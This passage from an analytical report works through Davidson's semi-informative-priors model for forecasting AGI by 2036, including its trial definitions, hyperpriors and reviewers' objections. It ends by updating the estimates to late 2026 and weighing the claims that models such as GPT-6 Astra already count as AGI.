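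A forecaster can also offset a change in v by choosing a different N. A roughly 50% chance of AGI in the first century requires N = 100 with one virtual success and N close to 50 with half of one. Reducing v from 1 to 0.5 then lowers the forecast for 2036 from 8.9% to 8.0%. If N stayed at 100, the forecast would fall to 6.4%.

A very early start date sharply lowers the forecast unless years are weighted by technological progress. Possible start dates include 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, and about 1650, by which time philosophers were trying to represent reasoning in symbols. One could also argue for 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since civilisation began. Starting then cuts the forecast to about 0.2% whatever the value of N. Davidson considers this misleading because technology progressed so slowly in ancient times. When he weights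 each year by growth in French income per person, as a measure of technological progress, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count as only 139 modern years, and the forecast for N = 300 is 3.1%. Weighting by world population gives 2.9%, and weighting by economic growth gives 2.7%.

This correction accounts for the fact that a year of effort in 3000 BC did not have the same chance of producing AGI as a year in 1990. Critics think the chance also differed between 1960 and 2020.

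### The objection to a constant chance

The online reader who objected to a constant chance over long periods thought that this assumption made the whole model worthless. The reader argued that the earliest attempts at an invention have practically no chance of succeeding, and that later attempts do little better until researchers have met the necessary conditions, after which success quickly becomes almost inevitable. The model reverses this pattern, since with N = 300 the estimated chance of AGI was highest in the first year of research and has fallen ever since. The reader also denied that there is any clear-cut "first trial" to which one could give a probability.

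Another reader defended the assumption by citing Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of materials for his light bulb's filament. Each test was much like the others, and he would have finished far sooner if he had tried carbonised cotton thread first. The critic replied that this describes only the last stage of a long effort, and that inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb however many of them tried. According to the critic, inventors patented incandescent bulbs some forty years before Edison's, and nearly a century passed between the first prototype and mass production.

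The complaint about the first trial is easier to answer. With one virtual success, the formula depends only on the sum of N and n. Someone who starts counting in 1945 with N = 289 makes the same forecasts from 2021 onwards as someone who starts in 1956 with N = 300. The choice of first year therefore matters little, provided that the forecaster picks an N to match. In practice, Davidson sets N mainly by asking how likely success was within the first fifty or hundred years, and that question makes sense without a well-defined first attempt.

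The objection to the constant chance is harder to answer. One of Davidson's replies is to start counting only once success has become possible. If the first ten years of AI research had no chance of success, the count begins in 1966 and the forecast for N = 300 rises from 4.2% to 4.3%. He admits that this isn't fully satisfactory, since the real chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero.

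### Projects with several parts

A better reply builds the early difficulty into the model. Davidson considers the possibility that AGI consists of several parts, such as vision, language and planning, and arrives only when researchers have completed all of them. He gives each part its own succession-style model and treats the parts as independent.

If the project has two parts, each with N = 100, each part has a 50% chance of being completed within a century. The chance that both are complete by then is about 25%, the same as for a single project with N = 300. But the chance of AGI in the first year is 1 in 10,000 (1/100 × 1/100) instead of 1 in 300, and the chance within ten years is 0.8% instead of 3.2%.

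By 2020 the difference has mostly gone. The chance that both parts are complete within 64 years is (64/163)², or 15.4%, and within 80 years it is (80/179)², or 20.0%. Given no AGI by the end of 2020, the chance by the end of 2036 is

(20.0% − 15.4%) / (100% − 15.4%) ≈ 5.4%

which compares with 4.2% for a single project. With 100 parts it is 6.9%. The forecasts go up because the chance for the first century stays at 25%, so whatever the early years lose the later years gain.

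In Davidson's step-by-step models, researchers complete at most one step per trial, so the chance of AGI stays low for longer. With ten steps, the yearly chance overtook that of the single-project model after about fifty years. This addresses much of the critic's complaint about the early years, and shows that correcting the early estimates need not lower the forecast for 2036.

In Appendix 12 of his report, Davidson argues that the assumption of repeated trials isn't essential. With one virtual success, the probability that AGI first arrives in trial n, as seen from 1956, is roughly N/(N + n)². One can use that curve as the forecast without assuming trials with a constant chance of success. He then asks whether the forecast would change much under a different curve that reflected the same view of how hard AGI is and how much to learn from failure. A curve that is never updated on failure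 gives 5.2% for N = 300 and 15% for N = 100, compared with 4.2% and 8.9%. He expects most reasonable alternatives to stay within a factor of two, but he calls one version of the argument weak and says he spent little time looking outside his framework.

Davidson's reply to the critic's picture of a sudden threshold is stronger than it looks. Even if every invention becomes nearly inevitable once certain conditions hold, a forecaster who has no idea whether AI research will meet them in thirty years or three thousand must spread the probability over all those dates. This gives a smooth curve with a long tail, much like Davidson's. A constant yearly chance can therefore be a tolerable summary of what someone isolated since 1956 should believe, even though it is a poor account of how inventions happen.

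The critic's objection has some merit for people who haven't been in isolation. The framework can't represent the belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 but not in the decades before or after, which someone with good evidence about the remaining obstacles might hold. Davidson also gives results for a model with several parts that takes into account how many are unfinished. With Laplace's 50% chance of success on each part's first trial, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 20% if one part remains, 4% if two remain and 0.8% if three do.

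Even those figures depend on the extreme assumption that the parts are independent, so success with one is no evidence of how hard the others are. If AI researchers had completed 997 parts out of 1,000, the model would give the last three the same 0.8% chance as if researchers had completed none of the others.

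## Counting researchers and computing power, and the combined estimate

The calendar-year model treats every year since 1956 as an equal attempt at AGI. But about 22,400 people published AI research in 2019, compared with perhaps ten AI researchers in 1956, and they had far more computing power. Davidson therefore repeats the forecast, first defining trials by researcher-years and then by computing power. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8% with researcher-years and to 15% with computing power.

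### Trials based on researcher-years

The simplest approach, which Shlegeris used, is to count each year of work by one researcher as a trial, so that 2019 would contain 22,400 trials. With this unit and Laplace's 50% first-trial probability, Davidson gets a 71% chance of AGI by 2036. A lower first-trial probability would reduce that figure, but he rejects the unit for two other reasons. First, when a field grows exponentially, most of its work is always recent, so nearly all the probability of AGI falls within a period of about twenty years, and nobody in 1956 had grounds for choosing a particular period. Second, failure stops lowering the forecast. After 1,000 years of ever-growing effort without AGI, a forecaster would be as confident as ever that it would arrive in the next year, because each year adds so many trials.

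Davidson instead defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 counts the same as going from 100,000 to 101,000. He derives this from a standard economic model of research, in which

rate of progress = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new work. If it is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is negative, ideas get harder to find. Davidson assumes only that φ is below 1, because during the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady rate. If R is the total researcher-years so far, the model then gives

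A = k × R^(1/(1 − φ))

where k is another constant. Each 1% increase in R therefore raises A by a fixed percentage. With φ at one half, for example, A rises by about 2%. If every 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so does every 1% increase in researcher-years. Davidson admits that this last assumption isn't trivial. He chose it because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort that AGI requires.

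When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, each year contains the same number of these trials, so 2020 still gets no more weight than 1957. Davidson chose the yearly first-trial probability of 1/300 with typical research fields in mind, so he sets the new one to give a field growing at a typical rate the same forecasts as before. The forecast therefore changes only if AI research grows faster or slower than other fields. His typical rate is 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. He uses 11% for AI because the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, found that peer-reviewed AI papers had increased by 11.4% a year over two decades.

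One can reproduce his central result by converting AI's growth into ordinary years, meaning years in which a field's total researcher-years grow by 4.3%. At 11% growth, each year of AI research is worth log(1.11)/log(1.043), or about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years to the end of 2020 then count as 159 failures, and the 16 years to the end of 2036 bring 40 more trials. The formula for the calendar-year model, with N = 300, gives

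40 / (300 + 159 + 40 − 1) ≈ 8%

Having two and a half times as many trials only doubles the forecast, because faster growth also adds to the past failures. If the growth rate is the same before and after 2020, the forecast therefore can't exceed 16/80, or 20%, however fast the field grows. Laplace's rule gives the same figure.

Davidson's low estimate of 2% combines N = 1,000 with 7% growth, and his high estimate of 15% combines N = 100 with 16% growth. The evidence on growth is poor. His sources imply rates between 3% and 21%, and they mostly count papers or conference attendance instead of researchers. With N = 300, that range gives forecasts from 3.2% to 11%.

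The forecast depends just as much on the typical growth rate of 4.3%. That rate is an average for American research as a whole, and Davidson points out that large, slow-growing fields may dominate it while smaller ones grow faster. If he uses 8.6%, the top of the range for individual fields in his data, the central forecast drops to 5.1%. If the successful projects behind his choice of N came from fields that grew as fast as AI, the adjustment would disappear and the forecast would return to 4%.

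The model also leaves out evidence from the growth in the number of researchers. People usually join a field because it seems to be making progress, so a rapid rise in researchers is evidence that earlier work went well. Davidson lists this omission as a drawback of every researcher-based trial he considered.

In the very long run, counting researcher-years makes the forecast more pessimistic, because the number of researchers can't grow exponentially forever. At 12.9% growth a year, there would be 360 million AI researchers by 2100, about 5% of today's world population. Once the number of researchers levels off, each 1% increase in total researcher-years takes longer than the last. If the number of researchers grows at that rate until 2100 and then stays constant, Davidson gets a 32% chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years, compared with 3% in the calendar-year model.

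### Trials based on computing power

For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop a single AI system. Davidson would have preferred the total used in all AI research, but that is harder to measure and forecast. Epoch AI notes that defining trials this way assumes that more computing for training is a key driver of AI progress.

The first-trial probability depends on how much a doubling of computing power is worth compared with a doubling of research. Davidson bases his estimate on OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 over seven years. That is about five and a half halvings. If researcher-years grew by 11% a year, they roughly doubled over the same period, so one doubling of research was worth about five doublings of computing power.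 Davidson concedes that his rules don't strictly allow this evidence, since the person isolated since 1956 knows nothing about how AI systems work.

Davidson starts the count with the computing that one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computing had fallen by a factor of 100 billion, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3, then the largest language model. Together these make nearly 18 tenfold increases in computing. He assumes that the price will fall by another factor of 100 by 2036, and that the largest training run will then cost $100 million in his conservative case and $100 billion in his aggressive case.

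If five doublings of computing power count as much as one doubling of research, each tenfold increase in computing power is equivalent to about 11 ordinary years. The increases up to 2020 then count as 193 failed one-year trials. The conservative case adds 37 trials by the end of 2036, which gives a 7% probability of AGI by then, and the aggressive case adds 69, which gives 12%. The average is about 10%.

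The estimate depends heavily on how much research a doubling of computing power is assumed to equal. The aggressive case gives 22% if it equals a full doubling of research, and 8% if it equals only a tenth of one. Under the first assumption, even someone who starts with N = 3,000 gets 8% for 2036, compared with 0.5% in the calendar-year model. The spending forecast also brings in some inside-view evidence. Davidson says that $100 billion is plausible only if earlier systems turn out to be promising and profitable, so a forecaster who assumes that sum is also assuming a good deal about AI progress.

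Davidson's 15% estimate also relies on three other methods of assigning probabilities, all based on biology. A colleague's median estimate is that matching the human brain takes 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second.

- In the lifetime version, there is an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as many operations as a brain performs in its first thirty years, about 10²⁴. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³. The count starts in 1956, and the forecast is 12%.
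- In the evolution version, there is an even chance by the time a training run matches all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, which Cotra puts at 10⁴¹ operations. Trials start only at 10²¹ operations, enough to run a brain-sized program for two weeks while developers fix its bugs. The forecast is 18%.
- The last version spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the tenfold increases between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ operations, and leaves 20% for larger amounts. The forecast is 22%.

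Each of these forecasts averages the conservative and aggressive spending cases. Davidson gives the three biological versions and the research-based one equal weight, and gets about 15%. He doesn't literally believe any of the biological hypotheses and says they depart somewhat from the spirit of his report, which is fair because guesses about what AGI would need are inside-view evidence. Without the biological versions, the estimate from computing power would be about 10%.

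### The effect of a late start date

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The start date matters more here than in the calendar-year model, where it made little difference, because rapid growth adds more failures to the years before 2021. In the high case for researcher-years, the AI field grows at 16% a year and each year counts as 3.5 ordinary ones. Counting from 2000 instead of 1956 reduces the number of failures from 226 to 71. The number of trials still to come remains 56, so the forecast rises from 15% to 25%.

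For computing power, the late start in the last column is the amount of computing needed to run a human brain, according to Davidson's notes, although his table heads the column "2000". The 28% matches his even-spread version with aggressive spending. GPT-3 had used only about 300 times that starting amount, so there were hardly any failures to count.

The number of virtual successes also matters more than it did for calendar years. With half a virtual success instead of one, the central forecast for researcher-years falls from 8% to 6% and the high forecast from 15% to 9%. Davidson keeps both original estimates because he thinks the case for a later start roughly offsets this reduction. He had already allowed for a late start for computing power, so he lowers that central figure to 13%, though his summary still gives 15%.

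### Combining the models with a hyperprior

Davidson combines models based on the three kinds of trial using a hyperprior, a set of weights showing how much he believes each model, and revises the weights as the failures come in. The forecaster in the made-up case used the same calculation to shift belief from the easy hypothesis towards the hard one.

Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives equal weight to three calendar-year models with first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. Under these models, the chances of 64 failures in a row are 12%, 61% and 94%. After those failures, at the end of 2020, the weights have moved from a third each to 7%, 36% and 56%. The models' forecasts of AGI by 2036 are then 18%, 8.9% and 1.5%. The average forecast is 9.5% with the original weights and 5.4% with the revised ones.

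Davidson at first thought that revising the weights was optional, but he changed his mind after working through examples. In one, Alex presses a button that he thinks is equally likely to never work or to have a 50% chance of making a sound on each press. He must therefore think there is at least a 50% chance that he will never hear anything. But if he keeps his weights fixed, he gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound, which implies a 58% chance of a sound within three presses. These beliefs contradict each other, and someone could offer Alex a set of bets that he was certain to lose. He avoids this by becoming more doubtful about the button after each silent press.

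Revising the weights mostly affects models that made early success likely. When Davidson initially gives equal weight to his central calendar-year model and an aggressive computing-power model counted from 1956, the failures reduce the second model's weight from 50% to 23%, and the combined forecast falls from 13% to 8.3%. When he uses the evolution version instead, its weight rises to 55% because it starts counting so late that it includes almost no failures.

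This is convenient, but it is also a weakness of the method. A forecaster can give an optimistic model a recent start date so that earlier years without AGI don't count against it, and the hyperprior won't penalise the model for this. The late start needs a separate justification, such as the argument that AGI was out of reach before computers could match a brain.

### The possibility that AGI is impossible

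Davidson also includes the hypothesis that AGI will never arrive. A year without AGI is certain under this hypothesis, so each such year increases the hypothesis's weight.

How fast it grows depends on the model that holds the rest of the weight. Suppose the forecaster starts with 20% on "AGI is impossible" and 80% on Laplace's rule with yearly trials. Laplace's rule gave 64 failures a probability of only 1/65, so by the end of 2020 the weight on impossibility is

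0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/65) ≈ 94%

If the other 80% is on a model with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of 64 failures is 99/163, or 61%, and the weight rises only to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.61) ≈ 29%

In an online reply to a reader, Davidson gave 92% for the Laplace case instead of 94%. The formula produces 92% only with an initial weight of about 15%, or with about 45 failures instead of 64, so his figure is probably a mistake. His 29% for the other case is correct.

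Laplace's rule is the more optimistic model, but it leads to the lower forecast. It leaves 6% of the weight on AGI being possible and gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if it is possible, so the combined forecast is about 1%. A first-trial probability of 1/100 leaves 71% of the weight on AGI being possible and gives an 8.9% chance, so the combined forecast is 6.3%. When the trials are calendar years counted from 1956 and impossibility starts with 20% of the weight, the forecast peaks at about 8%, with a first-trial probability of around 1/33.

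Davidson doesn't think that 64 years without AGI should persuade anyone that it is impossible. He treats the size of the shift toward impossibility as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20, and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100. With his preferred 1/300, the weight on impossibility rises only from 20% to 23%, and the forecast for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%.

For the central estimate, Davidson gives an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible. Most experts think AGI is feasible in principle, and human beings show that general intelligence can exist, so the weight should be fairly small. He would give a higher weight to turning lead into gold being impossible. The 10% includes an increase he made to allow for the view that AGI has so many independent parts that a century of work has almost no chance of completing them.

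### The combined estimate

Davidson published three sets of inputs, with these results:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar years) | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
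| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly growth in researcher-years | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **AGI by the end of 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by the end of 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

The central weights and forecasts alone give a result close to the 8%. Each of the three kinds of trial has a weight of 30%, and their central forecasts are 4%, 8% and 15%. The impossibility hypothesis adds nothing, so the weighted average is 0.3 × (4% + 8% + 15%), or 8.1%.

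The full calculation gives 7.5%, which Davidson rounds up. It assumes that the largest training run in 2036 costs $1 billion, and it splits the weight on computing power into 15% for the evolution version, 10% for the lifetime version and 5% for the comparison with research. With these inputs, the formulas above give approximately the following figures.

| Model | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 | Revised weight | AGI by the end of 2036 |
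|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| Computing power, compared with research | 5% | 61% | 4% | 9% |
| Computing power, lifetime | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% |
| Computing power, evolution | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

The average forecast is 7.6% with the initial weights and 7.4% with the revised ones. The revision has little effect because the models that lose weight, researcher-years and the lifetime version, have middling forecasts. The calendar-year and impossibility models gain weight and lower the average, but the evolution version also gains weight and raises it.

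The evolution version is the only part of the central estimate with a late start date, and it relies on a hypothesis about animal evolution that Davidson calls highly speculative. This version has 15% of the initial weight and contributes nearly 3 of the estimate's 7.4 percentage points. If its weight were split between the other two computing-power versions in proportion to their existing weights, the estimate would fall to about 6%.

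Counting researchers and computing power mainly affects the estimates for the next few decades. For 2100, the calendar-year model with N = 300 gives 18% on its own, close to the combined 20%. This is partly because Davidson assumes that the rapid growth ends in 2036. After that, the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year, spending on the largest training run stays constant, and the price of computing halves every two and a half years.

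Davidson considers the low and high estimates reasonable bounds, though he calls both quite extreme because each combines cautious or bold assumptions about several independent inputs. They are not a statistical confidence interval. The failures so far hardly change the weights in the low estimate, because its calendar-year and researcher-year models gave 94% and 90% chances of no AGI by 2020.

Davidson says he set all four rows of initial weights by intuition, though he had some reasons for treating the three kinds of trial equally. Researcher-years and computing power take more information into account but also involve more speculation, and he thinks these considerations roughly balance. Anyone who already had AI's rapid growth in mind when choosing the yearly first-trial probability should give more weight to calendar years, to avoid counting the growth twice. Davidson tried not to do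 this.

Epoch AI regards the choice of reference classes and the upward adjustments for researchers and computing power as the two most important parts of the framework. The adjustments raise the forecast from 4% to 8%, so a reader who accepts the calendar-year model but doubts the growth assumptions has little reason to go much above 4%.

### Objections from academic reviewers

Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser reviewed the report together. Davidson's reply to them contains his longest discussion of the objection that AI research isn't a series of identical trials. He also credits them with connecting the number of virtual successes to the reference classes. AGI might belong to several classes that differ widely in difficulty, which supports Davidson's preference for a low number.

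Another academic reviewer, who has himself proposed a different rule for decisions under uncertainty, thought the report was the most serious attempt to forecast AGI that he had seen, but wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. The draft he read gave a range of 1% to 17% and a central estimate of 7%. He accepted that 7% was probably as reasonable as any other single figure, but his main objection was to using a single probability measure at all.

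He illustrated the problem with two coins, one known to be fair and one with an unknown bias. We would give heads a probability of 50% for either coin, although we know much more about the first. The hyperprior averages several models into one forecast, which likewise hides how far they disagree. The reviewer would keep the models separate, give each a weight that changes with the evidence, and choose the action that minimises the worst weighted regret. Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best one available.

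Davidson replied that combining the models is fine for anyone who wants to maximise expected value, and that he wanted to start with the simplest analysis. To compare decision rules, he would have needed to specify what people might do about AGI and how good or bad each result would be. He agreed that the comparison would be useful further work, and gave an example of how the rules can differ.

In the example, someone must decide whether to invest in AI safety research. Investing is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Five models have equal weight, and only one of them implies that AGI is near. The expected value of investing is 3/5, which is less than 1, so a person who maximises expected value doesn't invest. But if AGI is near, not investing is worth 2 less than investing, while if AGI is far away, investing is worth 1 less than not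 investing. A person who wants to minimise their largest possible regret therefore invests.

The example shows that the objection is about how to use the 8%, not whether it is correct. Someone who maximises expected value would make the same decision whether the 8% comes from models that all give 8% or from models ranging from 0% to 16%. That spread can change the decision for someone who follows the reviewer's rule, so that person needs each model's forecast and weight as well as the average.

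The same reviewer thought that the report paid too little attention to changes over time. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, a forecaster should recalculate the inputs after each one. A government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to AGI, and either event would change the chance of success. He suspected that ten clever people could easily think of more missing factors. Davidson agreed that the report probably omits such "unknown unknowns", and said that readers should treat its results as one perspective on when AGI will arrive rather than a comprehensive analysis.

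## The same models at the end of 2026

Davidson's figures for 2036 assume that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. If it still hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, 70 years will have passed without AGI instead of 64, and only ten years will remain before the deadline. The last column below shows this report's own calculation from those numbers, using Davidson's calendar-year model with one virtual success and a 1956 start date. Davidson did not publish these figures.

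| First-trial probability | AGI by the end of 2036, given none by the end of 2020 | AGI by the end of 2036, given none by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

By the end of 2026, every estimate is three-eighths lower than in 2020. In Davidson's formula, m/(N + n + m − 1), m is the number of years left and n is the number of years that have passed without AGI. Each further year without AGI lowers m by one and raises n by one, so the denominator stays at N + 79 and the estimate falls by a sixteenth of its 2020 value. By the end of 2035, with one year left, the central estimate would be 1/379, or about 0.3%.

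This drop comes almost entirely from the shorter window rather than from six more years without AGI. For a full sixteen years from the end of 2026, the model with N = 300 gives a probability of 4.16%, compared with 4.22% for the sixteen years from the end of 2020. The median year for AGI moves from 2383 to 2395.

The model doesn't take into account how capable AI systems are, so it would give the same results if AI research had made no progress since 2020. Davidson listed this omission among the framework's weaknesses, but in 2021 he thought it made the near-term estimates too high. The best AI systems were then far less capable than AGI, which was a good reason to expect at least a few more years without it. By the end of 2026 AI systems could do much more, so the same omission may well make the estimates too low.

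If the field has kept growing at the 11% a year that Davidson assumed, the estimates based on researcher-years also fall, the central one from 8% to 5%, the low one from 2% to 1.4%, and the high one from 15% to 9%.

### Computing power since 2020

In the computing-power version, each 1% increase in the largest training run counts as a trial, so the number of failures since 2020 depends on how fast the largest runs have grown.

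Even in Davidson's aggressive case, where the largest training run in 2036 costs $100 billion, the computing power used in the largest run grows only about 2.5-fold a year from GPT-3 in 2020.

Actual growth has been about twice as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It also estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is nearly 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 took. Grok 4 held the record in September 2025, when RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ operations before June 2027.

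The table shows how this affects the version that compares computing power with research, if Davidson's assumptions about 2036 stay the same. The figures in the last column are again new calculations.

| Cost of the largest run in 2036 | Growth assumed from 2020 to 2036 | Share of those trials used up by Grok 4 | Estimate for 2036 at the end of 2020 | Estimate for 2036 at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
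| $100 million | 2,200-fold | 97% | 7% | 0.2% |
| $1 billion | 22,000-fold | 74% | 9% | 2% |
| $100 billion | 2.2 million-fold | 51% | 12% | 6% |

Companies therefore used up the trials much faster than Davidson forecast. If the 2036 run stays the same size, faster growth before 2027 lowers the remaining probability, because more trials have failed and fewer are left.

However, the 0.2% isn't a usable forecast, because it is based on the largest run in 2036 being only 30% bigger than Grok 4. The $1 billion case allows for a run 13 times bigger than Grok 4, a size the industry would reach in less than two years at its recent pace.

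The 6% figure has better support. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That sum covers much more than one training run, but it makes a $100 billion run ten years later seem less far-fetched than it did in 2021.

Much faster growth than that is hard to sustain. If growth continued at fivefold a year for another ten years, a training run would then cost about $750 trillion at the prices Davidson assumed for 2036, several times the world's annual economic output. Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after 2027, because about a third of the increase since 2018 came from longer training runs, and runs may stop getting longer. Developers could make up for this by using more chips.

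One can also update Davidson's combined estimate to the end of 2026, keeping his initial weights and assuming that Grok 4 is the largest run by then. His 8% (7.4% before rounding) falls to about 3% if the largest run in 2036 costs $1 billion, as he assumed, and to about 5% if it costs $100 billion. Choosing between these results requires a forecast of spending, which can't be derived from the number of failed trials.

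These results also depend on Grok 4 being the largest training run. Companies rarely publish the size of their runs, and Epoch AI labels its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative" because it is based largely on guesses about how the model compares with others. If someone has secretly completed a run ten times the size of Grok 4's, the 6% falls to 4%.

A bigger problem is that the largest single training run may no longer measure effort well. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies now use a lot of their computing power to test training methods. It adds that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any other model but was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

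Total computing has meanwhile kept growing. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected the number of GPT-4-scale runs the largest data centre could complete in a month to more than double by the end of 2026. Epoch AI dates the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to February 2025, and its trend implies about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Counting trials by total computing, as Davidson would have preferred, might therefore add more failed trials since 2025 than counting them by the record for a single run.

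### Claims that AGI has already arrived

All these estimates assume that nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, and some prominent people in the industry think somebody has.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Brockman shared Huang's claim and added that the AGI era might have begun with "this model, the last one, or the next one".

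OpenAI itself was more cautious. Its launch materials made no formal claim to AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions to see whether it can work out the rules and the goal. People solve essentially all of these environments. Astra scored 99.9% with a custom setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7% on the standard version, which wipes that reasoning after every move so that different companies' models can be compared fairly.

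According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called Astra the best model it had ever tested but didn't accept the result as proof of AGI. The puzzles are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most real-world problems. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh objected that the test covers only one part of intelligence, and said there will probably never be a single test for something defined as general.

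Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry's claims, complained that Huang had offered no evidence or definition. Marcus published his own ten-point definition and judged that Astra met one or two of the points.

Some academics had argued months before Astra that AGI already existed. EuroZprávy.cz's *Je hotovo. Umělá inteligence dosáhla lidské úrovně, tvrdí část vědců* describes an article in *Nature* by researchers in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. They argue that general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth across several fields, not perfection or mastery of every task, because even Albert Einstein and Marie Curie would fail a standard that required expertise in everything.

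This is a reasonable point about the word "intelligence", but it doesn't make a failed trial in Davidson's model a success. His definition of AGI covers virtually any cognitive task, so a single person would not meet it.

### The Cybernews survey

In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers when they expected AGI, and 22.3% answered that it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Another 24.3% expected AGI within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible.

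The 22.3% is 23 of 103 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would leave the true share anywhere between about 15% and 31%, and people who answer online questionnaires are rarely a random sample. Cybernews accepted anyone who had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, including unreviewed preprints, and 43.7% of the respondents came from Europe.

The survey is better evidence of disagreement than of where the field as a whole stands. In it, 52.4% said that AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* attributes the split partly to continuing disagreement over what AGI means. That seems right, because respondents can interpret "a wide range" of tasks differently. "A wide range" is also a much lower standard than Davidson's "virtually any".

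### Whether AI meets Davidson's definition

Astra's results on practical work suggest that it doesn't yet meet Davidson's definition of AGI, which requires the ability to do "virtually any cognitive task". Business Standard reports scores of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating whole workflows. These percentages aren't conclusive by themselves, because a skilled person might not score 100% either.

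Epoch AI published a more direct comparison in November 2026. It gave six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, real tasks from its own work and judged them by the standard it would expect of an employee. None met it. The tasks came from one research organisation, so they can't show how AI performs at most jobs. But a definition that covers virtually every cognitive task isn't met if no available system can do a substantial class of ordinary office work well enough, and Epoch AI seems to have found such a class. If so, there is no need to check whether the systems cost more than a person would.

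On Davidson's definition, 2026 was very probably another year without AGI, so the count of 70 failed years stands. Someone who prefers a looser definition would have to check whether AGI has already been achieved under that definition before using the same count and percentages. If it has, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 100%.

Even a slight chance that AGI already exists changes the estimate more than most of the inputs Davidson examined. Suppose a forecaster accepts the 2.6% but thinks there is a 5% chance that some existing system already qualifies. The chance that AGI exists by the end of 2036 is then 5% + 95% × 2.6%, or about 7.5%, nearly three times the original figure.

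### Progress that a failed trial leaves out

The dispute over Astra also shows a limit of any rule that updates on a yes-or-no result. A year in which AI systems learn to do half of all office work counts as one failure, the same as a year in which they learn nothing. Either way, the estimate for the following year falls slightly, and it keeps falling until somebody declares success, when it jumps to 100%.

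Davidson's version with several independent parts can account for partial success if the forecaster specifies how many parts remain. With Laplace's 50% chance on each part's first trial, a forecaster who thought at the end of 2020 that two parts were unfinished would have given AGI a 4% chance by the end of 2036. If researchers have completed one of them by the end of 2026, the forecast rises to 12%, the chance of completing the other within ten years. If both are still unfinished, the forecast falls to 1.5%.

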